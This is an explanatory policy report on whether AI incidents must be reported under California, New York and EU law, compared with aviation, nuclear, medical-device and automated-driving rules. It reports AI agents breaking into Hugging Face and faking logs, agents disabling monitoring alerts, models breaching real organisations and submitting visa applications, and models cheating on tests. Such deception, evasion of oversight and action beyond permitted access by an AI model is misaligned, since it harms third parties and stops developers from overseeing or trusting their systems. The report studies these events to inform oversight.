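There is also a reasonable case that the attack had to be reported. The test in the act is what the manner of the deception demonstrates, not how much damage followed. Hundreds of agents attacked a company for more than two days while hiding some of their activity, and their developer didn't notice. That is at least some evidence that a more harmful attack could get as far. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot" and said it was evidence that highly capable agents can now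 work around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed.

The act also doesn't make clear what baseline to use when judging whether the risk increased. If the baseline is what the developer believed beforehand, only an unexpected event shows an increase. The Attorney General now argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". On this reading, that would help OpenAI argue that it had nothing to report.

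With the August evidence, the state would probably win the arguments about deception and about the evaluation. Either side could win the argument about risk. A cautious company would have filed a report, but a company that didn't file could defend its decision and could face a penalty of at most $1 million.

### The state's answer

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under Senate Bill 53, according to Mission Local. The article doesn't record which condition he thought was missing.

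If OpenAI discovered a critical safety incident on 20 July, its 15 days to report it ended on 4 August, before the hearing. But METR published its findings about faked logs more than two weeks after the hearing, so Snow may have given his answer without the strongest evidence of deception. A spokesperson for his office later told Mission Local that the act isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is correct, but it doesn't address whether this incident involved deceiving the developer.

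The answer also depends on facts that only OpenAI has, including what it knew and when, and what it concluded about catastrophic risk in its confidential assessments before and after July. Mission Local reports that the company has acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May, but METR and Redwood examined only the period from 26 June to 13 July and agreed not to assess the company's response. If OpenAI learned of the faked logs after it learned of the attack, it could argue that the 15 days began on the later date.

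Arnold and Llerena consider this circular, because often nobody can tell whether an incident involved deception, or points to a greater risk, without the information that reports are meant to gather. They add that a report would have contained very little anyway. The existing state laws require not much more than a date and a short summary, which OpenAI's voluntary statement of 21 July already provided. So a duty to report would have mattered most if Hugging Face had never noticed the intrusion and OpenAI had decided to say nothing.

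### New York's original definition

The first version of New York's RAISE Act would probably have covered the attack. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and by the time Governor Hochul signed it that December, she had agreed with legislators to amend it substantially, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. The original version required reports of "safety incidents". *New York’s RAISE Act’s Implications for AI Companies* (Palfreyman, 2026) explains that this term covered critical harm, and also a model acting by itself and "other than at the request of a user" if the developer had demonstrable evidence that critical harm had become more likely. Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage, according to DWT.

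That threshold is a higher number of people than California's, but the definition is easier to meet. It doesn't require deception, the increase in risk doesn't have to be "material", and Palfreyman and DWT mention no exclusion for evaluations. OpenAI could have argued that the agents were acting at a user's request because they were still pursuing the task its researchers had set. But the researchers had asked for attacks on test problems, and it would be strange to read "request" as covering a break-in they had tried to prevent. The original act also listed critical failures of technical controls, and a test environment that fails to contain hundreds of agents looks like one.

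The dispute would then have been about the evidence of increased risk. As in California, OpenAI could have argued that an attack without casualties is weak evidence about the risk of one with 100 casualties. That argument would have been harder to make here, because the attack only had to provide some demonstrable evidence that such harm had become more likely, and OpenAI itself had called it a warning shot.

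OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report. If that period had started on 20 July, it would have ended on 23 July, two days after the company told the public. This is hypothetical because New York replaced the definition in March 2026, and DWT expected even the original act to take effect only in January 2027.

State Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that he believes his Senate Bill 1047, a broader California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. He is not a neutral judge of his own bill. In July he had told KQED that he still considered Senate Bill 53 strong.

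### The European categories

In the EU, the answer depends on whether one applies the AI Act's definition of a serious incident or the voluntary Code of Practice.

The harms in the Act's definition are hard to find in this case. No public account mentions a death or damage to anyone's health. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, so a serious and irreversible disruption is unlikely, even if the company counted as critical infrastructure. The company's costs would count as harm to property only if they were serious.

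The item on fundamental rights is the most likely to cover the attack, because EU data protection law protects a fundamental right and the item sets no minimum severity. If the agents copied personal data about European users, the Act might require a report. According to KQED, it was still unclear in late July whether the agents had taken any customer or partner data.

The Code is much easier to apply. It gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving one of their models. Its examples concern model weights, but a break-in by hundreds of agents fits the general wording well. The European Commission lists OpenAI as a signatory. OpenAI suspected its own models by 20 July, so its first report would have been due by 25 July.

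OpenAI could have made the general objection that a voluntary code can't widen the Act. It could also have argued that the Act didn't cover the unreleased model during testing, but that argument wouldn't have applied to GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI had already released it in Europe. It is unclear whether OpenAI sent a report, and in July Arnold and Llerena still described enforcement as being in the future.

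### Australian government data and Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's models also gained access to non-public data on Australian government websites. The case involved a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The dates that matter for reporting are when the models got in, when OpenAI found out, and when it told the Australian government. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* dates the access to June 2026 but doesn't give the other two dates.

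How much a wider reporting rule could have achieved depends on when OpenAI discovered the unauthorised access. If OpenAI knew in June, a duty to report such access could have alerted regulators before the attack on Hugging Face. If it found out only when it reviewed its records afterwards, no reporting rule would have helped in time, and the failure was in monitoring. The date of the notice also matters, because people can't protect themselves until someone tells them their data is exposed.

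Senate Bill 53 probably didn't require a report in either case. A loss of privacy is not a death or an injury, and the act doesn't require anyone to tell the victim. California's data-breach law does require disclosure, but KQED describes it as applying to companies that have been hacked, so it may not cover the developer whose model did the hacking.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026), the tests dated back to April and Anthropic had misconfigured them. Malicious code from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

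Senate Bill 53 didn't cover these breaches either, according to Mission Local. The case for reporting them looks weaker than for the attack on Hugging Face. If a badly configured test lets a model reach a real company's network, the model may attack it without deceiving anyone, so the breaches would probably not meet the first condition of the deception category. This makes little difference to the three organisations, because their systems were still breached and the developer disclosed it more than three months after the earliest tests.

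### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The first claim is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to IBTimes UK, the state alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its testing and allowed its agents into other people's systems. The second claim is that the testing is a public nuisance, meaning it affects a community or a considerable number of people. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* and TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* describe the same two claims.

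The caption of the complaint cites the statutes behind those claims but not Senate Bill 53. The state could still invoke the act, because the ban on "unlawful" practices lets it rely on breaches of other laws. But none of these accounts describes a failure to report as a ground for the suit.

OpenAI rejects the state's account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit seems to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since July. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

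OpenAI has acknowledged to the state more than 80 losses of control over agents it was testing, according to the complaint. IBTimes UK notes that these are the company's own reports of lost control, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The public had no way to learn this number from the reporting system. None of these incidents was reportable under the "loss of control" category unless it injured someone.

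A later event may fit the deception category better than the Hugging Face attack does. In early October, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI said that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The exclusion for evaluations might not apply, because the agents were in internal use. The monitoring was also presumably OpenAI's own. The company would still have to judge whether the agents had used deception or had only switched something off, and whether the event showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The public would probably not know if OpenAI filed a report.

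State officials have had to find out about these events by asking. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that Pennsylvania had joined a coalition of states demanding information from the company. Alabama, another member, followed its letter with a subpoena in August, according to the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported that California issued its own subpoena at the end of September. A subpoena can require far more information than California's reporting form does, but the California Attorney General's Office complains that OpenAI has answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen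 messages.

The civil penalties are hard to predict. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum under Senate Bill 53 for a single unreported incident. The total could be far larger if the court counted violations another way, for example by the number of customers OpenAI misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it tests models, which could cost the company much more.

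California can therefore use general consumer and nuisance law to pursue conduct that its AI reporting law probably doesn't cover. This is slow, since the suit came four months after the attack, and it works only if the state hears of an event. Hugging Face detected the July attack and announced it, so investigators knew what to ask about. OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German website in May, but that became public only when Reuters reported it in September, as Mission Local notes.

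## How do aviation, nuclear power, medical devices and automated driving define a reportable event?

Airlines, nuclear power plants and medical device manufacturers in the United States must report some dangerous failures even when nobody is harmed. Companies that run automated cars must report only crashes, so their rule is the closest of the four to California's AI law, although it covers some minor crashes. In all four industries, the company initially decides whether to report, as an AI developer does. It usually has less discretion than an AI developer, because the rules mostly describe failures that staff can observe and because regulators have other ways to check.

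| Industry | Trigger | Who judges | Time limit | What the public sees | Protection for staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | An accident, or a failure on a fixed list | The operator at first; federal investigators classify crashes | Immediately; written accident report in 10 days | Investigation reports; anonymised voluntary reports | Law against retaliation; limited immunity for voluntary reports |
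| Nuclear power | Emergencies, and conditions that could have disabled a safety function | The plant, with federal inspectors on site | One, four or eight hours; written report in 60 days | Event notices and most written reports | Law against retaliation |
| Medical devices | A death or serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause one if it recurred | The manufacturer | 30 days; five working days if urgent | A searchable database of reports | No federal retaliation law specific to devices |
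| Automated driving | A crash with the system in use | The manufacturer or operator | Five days for serious crashes; monthly for others | Crash data, with some descriptions removed | Law against retaliation; possible cash awards |

### Aviation: a list of failures

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air crashes. Its *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft*, usually known as Part 830, in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines an accident as an occurrence, between the first person boarding for a flight and the last one leaving, in which someone dies or suffers a serious injury or the aircraft suffers substantial damage.

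Part 830 also defines "serious" injury and "substantial" damage. An injury is serious if, for example, it requires more than 48 hours in hospital or fractures any bone, apart from simple fractures of fingers, toes or the nose. A broken wrist is therefore enough to make an event an accident. Damage is substantial if it affects the aircraft's strength, performance or handling and would normally require a major repair, but dented skin or the failure of one engine does not count. The EU's AI Act has no such list for "serious harm" to a person's health.

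An incident is anything else in the operation of an aircraft that "affects or could affect the safety of operations". That covers a huge number of events, and operators don't have to notify the NTSB of most of them. They must do so immediately for accidents and for events on a fixed list, which includes the following:

- a flight control system malfunctions or fails;
- a fire breaks out in flight;
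- illness or injury prevents a required crew member from doing normal duties;
- more than half of the cockpit's electronic displays lose all their information;
- an airline's aeroplane lands on a taxiway or the wrong runway.

A crew can usually tell whether one of these events has happened without estimating how close the aircraft came to crashing. A few entries require more judgement. For instance, a warning from the collision avoidance system counts only if the pilots had to follow it to avert a substantial risk of collision. That test is still much easier to apply than California's condition that a model's deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The NTSB can revise the list, and it has amended the section containing it four times since 1988.

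The operator decides whether to call the NTSB, but after a crash the Board's own investigators and engineers determine whether the event was an accident or an incident, as Hodges and Crookshanks explain in *Accident or Incident* (2021). The operator must send a written report within 10 days of an accident, but for a listed incident only if the Board asks for one. In both cases, it must preserve the flight recordings, maintenance records and internal documents about the event until the Board allows otherwise. A short first notice is therefore less of a problem, because investigators can examine the evidence themselves.

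Charter and commuter airlines also report equipment faults to their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). *Service difficulty reports*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, covers even a false fire warning during a flight.

### NASA's confidential reports

None of these duties requires a report when a pilot misreads an instruction and corrects the mistake in time. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington and flew into a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

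The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in April 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and anyone else can use it to report an actual or potential hazard. The FAA helps pay for the system, but NASA runs it because NASA has no power to punish airlines or their staff. Two analysts screen each report within five working days. They remove details that could identify anyone, send the reporter back the part of the form with their name on it as proof of filing, and eventually destroy the original, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. Some of the anonymised reports go into a public database.

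The FAA promises not to ask NASA for reports and not to use them in enforcement, and a federal regulation backs the second promise. It also offers reporters a limited immunity. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), someone who has broken a rule can avoid a fine or the suspension of a licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unqualified or incompetent;
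- the FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years;
- the person filed a report with NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

Filing a report removes the penalty, but the FAA can still record a violation if it learns of one from another source. Reports of accidents and crimes are not confidential, and NASA forwards them to the relevant agencies with the reporter's name attached. A pilot who wants protection from an employer has to rely on a different law, usually called AIR21, which bars airlines, their contractors and aircraft manufacturers from retaliating against employees who report suspected breaches of air safety rules.

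The system received 106,087 reports in 2023, up from 90,100 in 2014. In 2025 it was averaging about 11,000 a month, according to AIN's *ACSF ASAP Reports Dip Altitude Deviation Still Tops* (2025). NASA's *Supporting Statement* for the same year put the upper range at about 126,000 reports a year, with around 85% coming through airlines that forward their employees' reports. So the system depends heavily on companies that already collect these reports.

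Few reports lead directly to a warning. NASA has issued more than 8,150 safety alerts from over 2.3 million reports, or roughly one for every 280. It has no authority to fix the problems reported, and its *ASRS Database Online* cautions that NASA does not verify submissions. But analysts can also use the reports in bulk. NASA says the reports contributed to collision avoidance equipment and to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity in the cockpit during critical phases of flight.

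The number of voluntary reports is a poor measure of safety. It fell to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet. In 2025, the Air Charter Safety Foundation saw fewer reports in a separate scheme for airline and charter staff, and AIN reports that the foundation couldn't rule out that employees had stopped taking part. Collecting data also doesn't guarantee that anyone learns from it. AVweb's *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025* reports that the Department of Transportation's inspector general found the FAA has no integrated approach to analysing its data on runway incursions (when an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway without permission).

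### Nuclear power: systems that could have failed

Nuclear plants have the widest danger-based trigger of the four industries. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, a plant must tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) about any event or condition that "could have prevented the fulfillment of the safety function" of systems it needs for four purposes:

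- shutting down the reactor and keeping it safely shut down;
- removing the heat that the fuel still produces after shutdown;
- controlling the release of radioactive material;
- limiting the consequences of an accident.

A nuclear plant must report some faults that have not caused a leak or overheating. For example, if engineers discover that a design error would have stopped every emergency cooling pump in a system from starting, the plant must report this within eight hours, even if it has never needed the pumps. If only one pump was faulty and another in the same system could have done the job, the plant need not report the fault under this rule.

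Other events have shorter limits. A plant has one hour to report a declared emergency and four hours to report the start of a shutdown that its operating rules require. The four-hour limit also applies to an event related to public health and safety if the plant plans a news release about it or has told another government agency about it. While an event continues, the plant must keep the NRC informed, including about any "plant behavior that is not understood". A similar requirement could often apply to an AI developer, since it may know what an agent did long before it knows why.

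The nuclear reporting rule deals with tests more carefully than California's AI law does. If the emergency cooling system starts because a test called for it, the plant does not have to report it. The exception covers only an activation that "results from and is part of a pre-planned sequence", so an unplanned activation during a test is still reportable. Under a similar exception for AI, an attack on a practice target would not be reportable, because the evaluators planned it, but an agent leaving the practice environment and breaking into a real company would be.

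The plant must also send a full written report on most of these events within 60 days of discovering them. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensee event report system* requires a narrative that is clear to an expert who doesn't know the plant. The report must also give the known causes of each failure, assess what backup equipment was available, identify earlier similar events at the plant and describe plans to prevent a repeat. The requirement generally covers events that happened within three years before the plant discovered them. By comparison, California's AI form requires a short and plain description.

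When the NRC proposed a new rule on component failures, industry commenters objected that plants would have to screen every failure and would submit many reports with little or no safety significance. According to the Federal Register's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000), the NRC kept the criterion but limited it to a single cause that could have disabled two or more trains (independent sets of safety equipment) in different systems. This excluded isolated faults but kept those that could disable a plant's backups. The European Commission also worries about receiving too many AI reports, but the NRC could narrow its rule because engineers knew which combinations of failures were dangerous.

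Nuclear plants also make the first judgement about whether an event is reportable. But the NRC stations its own inspectors at every operating plant, and they can ask why the plant did not report an event they saw in the control room records. The NRC publishes event notices and most written reports, leaving out sensitive security information. A separate rule, reproduced on FindLaw, covers cyberattacks, including ones that could have affected safety functions. Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act protects workers who raise nuclear safety concerns with their employer or the NRC.

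These rules may change. Power Magazine reports that in July 2026 the NRC proposed 17 changes to its reactor rules. The changes would affect several parts of its regulations, including Part 50, which contains both reporting rules, but they may not alter the reporting triggers.

Governments use the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) to tell the public how severe a nuclear event was. The International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the scale in 1990. It runs from 0, for no safety significance, to 7, for a major accident such as Chernobyl. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. An event can reach level 3 without releasing any radiation if it left a plant with almost no working protection against an accident, so officials can use the scale to tell the public that an event was serious even though it did no harm.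 Countries use the scale voluntarily, and it does not determine what American plants must report.

### Medical devices: what if it happened again?

Under Part 803 of the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) regulations, a medical device manufacturer must report if it has information that reasonably suggests one of its devices may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it recurred in the same device or a similar one the manufacturer sells.

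Under the second trigger, whether a malfunction must be reported doesn't depend on whether it happened to hurt anyone. Suppose an infusion pump delivers ten times the right dose, but a nurse notices and disconnects it before the patient is harmed. The manufacturer still has to consider what would probably happen if other pumps did the same, since the next nurse might not notice. If a type of malfunction has already caused a death or serious injury, FDA guidance is to presume that it is likely to do so again, until two years pass without another case or the manufacturer shows that the chance is remote.

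A medical device manufacturer has 30 days to report an event, or five working days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. The 30 days begin when any employee becomes aware of the event, even if the company's lawyers don't yet know. If the manufacturer later obtains information that the report should have contained, it must send that too, whereas California's AI law makes such updates optional. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries connected with devices, but not malfunctions, so a manufacturer may never hear about some near misses.

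The public can search the reports in a database called MAUDE, but for about two decades it was incomplete. The FDA let some manufacturers send periodic summaries of familiar problems instead of individual reports, and it did not add these "alternative summary reports" to the database. *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused by Scores of Medical Devices* (Christina Jewett, Kaiser Health News, 2019) found that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the FDA's internal collection since 2016. For surgical staplers in 2016, the public database contained 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions, while the internal collection contained nearly 10,000 reports of malfunctions.

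The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released data on about 5.7 million incidents. Accepting summaries was a defensible way to reduce the FDA's workload, since an agency learns little from the thousandth report of a known fault. But a lighter workload did not justify keeping the totals from doctors and patients. The manufacturers had followed the rules, which shows that a regulator can hide a problem even when companies report it properly.

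Staff at device companies have weaker whistleblower protection than airline or nuclear workers. Federal law protects employees who report food safety violations, but it has no equivalent for medical devices. Device company employees have to rely on more general laws, such as those on fraud against the government or shareholders.

### Automated driving: only crashes count

Since June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's (NHTSA) Standing General Order has required companies that make or operate automated vehicles to report crashes. The order covers both fully automated driving and more limited systems that steer and brake while a human driver remains responsible. A crash counts if the system was in use within the 30 seconds before it, so it still counts if the system handed control to the driver a moment before impact.

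NHTSA amended the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, such as those that kill someone, send someone to hospital, involve a pedestrian or cyclist, or set off an airbag. A crash involving a driver assistance system is no longer reportable merely because a vehicle was towed away. Companies must report less serious crashes of fully automated vehicles monthly if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000. The amendment loosened the rule, but the $1,000 threshold is still a millionth of the $1 billion in California's definition of catastrophic risk.

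NHTSA's order doesn't require companies to report an automated car that runs a red light without hitting anyone. The order also has no agreed measure of how much driving each company has done, so a company with many crashes may just have many cars. NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies can ask it to withhold the written description of a crash, the software version, and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, as confidential business information. Tesla had the descriptions of its 2025 robotaxi crashes withheld, while readers could see Waymo's. Without the description, it can be impossible to tell whether an automated car hit a cyclist or a cyclist hit a stationary car.

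Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, shows that a report can be on time and still mislead. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The company's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging. According to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October.

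California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. In 2024, the company agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA and $112,500 to California's utilities regulator. It also admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. The payments total about $2.1 million, a small sum for a General Motors subsidiary. Losing the permits was much worse, because Cruise could no longer run its driverless service in the state, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

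The order clearly covered this crash, so the definition of a reportable event was not the problem. Investigators could compare the report with the car's video, but to check a report of an AI agent's attack they would need the developer's logs. Employees who knew about the omission could also have gone to NHTSA. Federal law protects staff of vehicle manufacturers, parts suppliers and dealerships who report safety defects or breaches of safety standards, and lets the government pay them up to 30% of the penalties if their information leads to more than $1 million in sanctions.

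### What would work for AI?

A list of observable failures would probably be the easiest thing to borrow. For AI, it could include an agent leaving its test environment, gaining access to a third party's computer system, or disabling the software that monitors it. Staff could recognise each of these without estimating the chance of more than 50 casualties. With such a list and the nuclear industry's limit of eight hours from discovery, OpenAI would have had to notify an authority of the attack on Hugging Face by 21 July 2026 at the latest, without first having to decide whether the agents had deceived it.

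A list that covered the important dangers would be harder to write. The NRC's four safety functions work because engineers understand how a reactor can release radiation and which systems prevent it. AI developers have something similar for model escapes, where isolation and monitoring are recognisable safeguards. They have no equivalent for a model that gives a patient bad medical advice or helps someone design a weapon, because every safeguard may appear to work while it does so.

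The device rule's recurrence test has a similar limit when applied to general-purpose models, because the effect of a repeated failure depends on a setting the developer may not be able to predict. A manufacturer knows that its infusion pump will be attached to patients, so it can work out what a repeated overdose would do. A general-purpose model that ignores an instruction might next do so in a spreadsheet or in a hospital's computer network.

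Licences also define much of what these industries must report. A nuclear plant's licence includes technical specifications, which set its operating limits, and the NRC can treat a breach of them as reportable without deciding how dangerous it was. AI developers need no such licence, but a law could instead require them to report any breach of the commitments in their published safety frameworks. This rule would be simple to apply, but the companies write those commitments themselves, so it would give them a reason to promise less.

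The immunity that NASA's system offers has no obvious counterpart either. Pilots value it because the FAA can suspend their licences, but no agency can suspend an AI engineer's licence. An engineer who wants to report a failure is more likely to worry that her employer will fire or sue her, and a regulator's promise not to punish her would not prevent that. Anonymity would also be difficult, because the description of an unusual AI failure could identify the team responsible even with the names removed. A report about a misread clearance could come from any of thousands of pilots.

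These reporting systems also need a regulator that can understand the reports. California's disaster agency and New York's financial regulator, chosen to receive AI reports, could hire specialists, but the NRC's recent experience suggests that expertise is easy to lose. The NRC has had unusually high staff turnover, and Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the people leaving were its most senior and experienced, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

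Researchers who have compared reporting across industries mostly recommend combining several systems. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and treats features such as anonymity, enforcement and the choice of agency as decisions that depend on a reporting system's purpose. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Lee Dixon and Frase, 2024) studies reporting in healthcare, transport and cybersecurity, and proposes mandatory reports for serious events, voluntary reports for others, and a way for the public to report. The aviation rules support this split between mandatory and voluntary reporting. The NTSB's list of reportable events can stay short partly because NASA collects voluntary reports of mistakes that are not on it.

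## Should a report wait until someone is harmed?

Airlines and nuclear plants must report some failures that hurt nobody, but AI developers mostly don't have to. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that most policy definitions of an AI incident depend on harm that has already happened. Since the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI and the Governor of California have both proposed wider definitions, and a bill in Congress would go further.

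Which trigger is better depends partly on what the reports are for. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes the aim of reporting in other fields as collecting information that can warn users, inform later regulation and improve practice. Near misses are useful for all three purposes. They are much less useful to a legislature that mainly wants to hold companies responsible for damage.

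### The case for waiting

An injury usually leaves evidence outside the company, such as hospital records, an insurance claim or a victim's complaint. If a developer hides an injury its agent caused, a prosecutor can prove the injury itself without having to prove that harm could have occurred. The two sides may still dispute whether the model caused it, but courts routinely decide such questions. A near miss may be recorded only in the developer's own logs, and people can disagree about how close it came to causing harm.

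Whether a report should wait for harm matters most where the state can fine a company for not reporting. California can seek up to $1 million for a failure to report, and the EU's maximum is far higher. It seems unfair to fine a company for misjudging a probability that competent engineers disagree about, while a fine for not reporting a death is much easier to justify.

A harm-based trigger is also harder to misuse. Suppose the law required reports of anything "dangerous", and an official wanted to punish a company for how its chatbot answers political questions. He could call the answers a danger to public order and demand reports on them, but he would have trouble claiming that they had broken someone's arm. (Not every harm is this concrete. The AI Act's category for breaches of fundamental rights would give him more to work with.)

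Waiting for harm also costs a company less, because it doesn't have to search its records for things that nearly happened. A company that must report every sign of danger needs staff to find and assess those signs, and it also has a reason to search less. Arnold and Llerena, who favour wider reporting, acknowledge a version of this problem. If the duty to report arises only from a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for that assessment, a company has an incentive to skip it or do it badly.

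Wider duties could also make serious reports easier to miss. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, and the OECD's monitor reached 435 in a single month at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). Models also often misbehave in small ways. Arnold and Llerena recount that METR, one of the groups that later examined the Hugging Face attack, found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. One model, asked to update a web app, took a screenshot of a fake version instead. If every such trick counted as a danger, a developer might file thousands of reports, and the one about an escaped agent could be overlooked.

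The database figures exaggerate the problem, however, because they cover all kinds of AI systems, while a law like California's binds only the few companies that train the largest models. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at a security company, counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026, and puts the likely total above 80. NASA receives more aviation reports than that on an average day. Mandatory reporting would presumably bring in more reports than the companies now disclose, but how many more depends on whether it covers every attempt to cheat or only, say, agents that leave their test environment.

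### The case for reporting danger

Arnold and Llerena argue that if companies report only deaths and enormous losses, the government and the public learn little that they don't already know. This is slightly too strong, because a hospital whose computers fail may not know that a developer's agent caused the failure, and a report could reveal that. But the report would arrive after the harm, and the state would have heard nothing about earlier escapes in which nobody got hurt.

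Earlier near misses can be just as informative as failures that cause harm. Whether a failure injures someone often depends on luck or on how alert a stranger is, and neither is evidence that the developer's controls work.

AI may also produce fewer minor accidents before a major one than other technologies do. A company can run thousands of copies of one model at once, all with the same flaws, so a flaw that has never hurt anyone could cause harm in many places on the same day. Nobody can yet point to a case in which such a flaw caused mass injuries, so this argument relies on a forecast.

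A developer may also never find out about the harm. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tested reporting criteria on hypothetical incidents and identified a class in which the developer can see the dangerous event but not its result. If a thief copies a model's weights, or a user gets the model's help with a biological weapon, the harm happens outside the developer's systems, and the developer will probably never know that a harm-based trigger has been met. This may be the best argument for a danger-based trigger, because it should persuade even a legislature that cares only about harm.

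The same paper doesn't call for reports of every danger. It would justify raising the alarm before any harm if three conditions hold together:

- there is little time to intervene;
- severe and irreversible harm is likely unless someone acts;
- no single party can see both the source of the risk and the harm that results.

The paper is about alerts between countries, so a high bar is reasonable. That bar would be too high for an ordinary report to a state office. The condition about likelihood also requires the kind of estimate that developers find difficult.

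A reporting trigger can also be too demanding without requiring harm. California's deception category requires a materially increased catastrophic risk. To judge whether the attack on Hugging Face showed one, an outsider would need to know how secure the test environment was, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how their safeguards differed from those of public models, and how hard it was to stop them. Arnold and Llerena list these among the questions still open in July, and a report is supposed to help answer them. The developer has most of the answers, but it benefits from concluding that the risk has not increased.

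This problem comes from requiring an estimate of risk. A danger-based trigger can avoid it by relying on events that staff can observe, such as an agent leaving its test environment.

### Arnold and Llerena's alternative

Arnold and Llerena would require reports of the information most likely to change how the government or the public understands the risks. They suggest information that is unexpected, that indicates advanced abilities in high-risk fields such as biology and hacking, or that exposes a failure of safety or security. Model theft and loss of control would be reportable even if they harmed nobody. Deception would be enough to require a report, but a report could also be required without it.

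They pair this wide scope with light reporting requirements. Reports under the existing state laws are so brief that the laws could cover many more events with little extra work, and legislators could keep the narrow definitions for more demanding disclosures. For many events, companies could report periodically. If a quick report would interfere with stopping an incident, they could send a simple notice first and a full account later. The law could also let companies anonymise and combine reports.

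*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an incident that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. A rule that requires reports only after harm would not cover this incident. Under Arnold and Llerena's test, the company would probably have to report it, because the model did something unexpected and the test setup failed to contain it, but a one-paragraph report would be enough.

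Their standard is vague as a legal test. A company would have to guess what outsiders already believe and whether an event would change their minds. Engineers who see strange behaviour every week may no longer find it surprising, and the state could fine the company if they guessed wrong. Arnold and Llerena want an agency to have narrow powers to refine the scope by regulation, which would help. But companies would then follow the agency's list, and the idea about outsiders' understanding would mainly guide the agency in writing it. An agency that can widen the list can also misuse that power, which is again the political worry.

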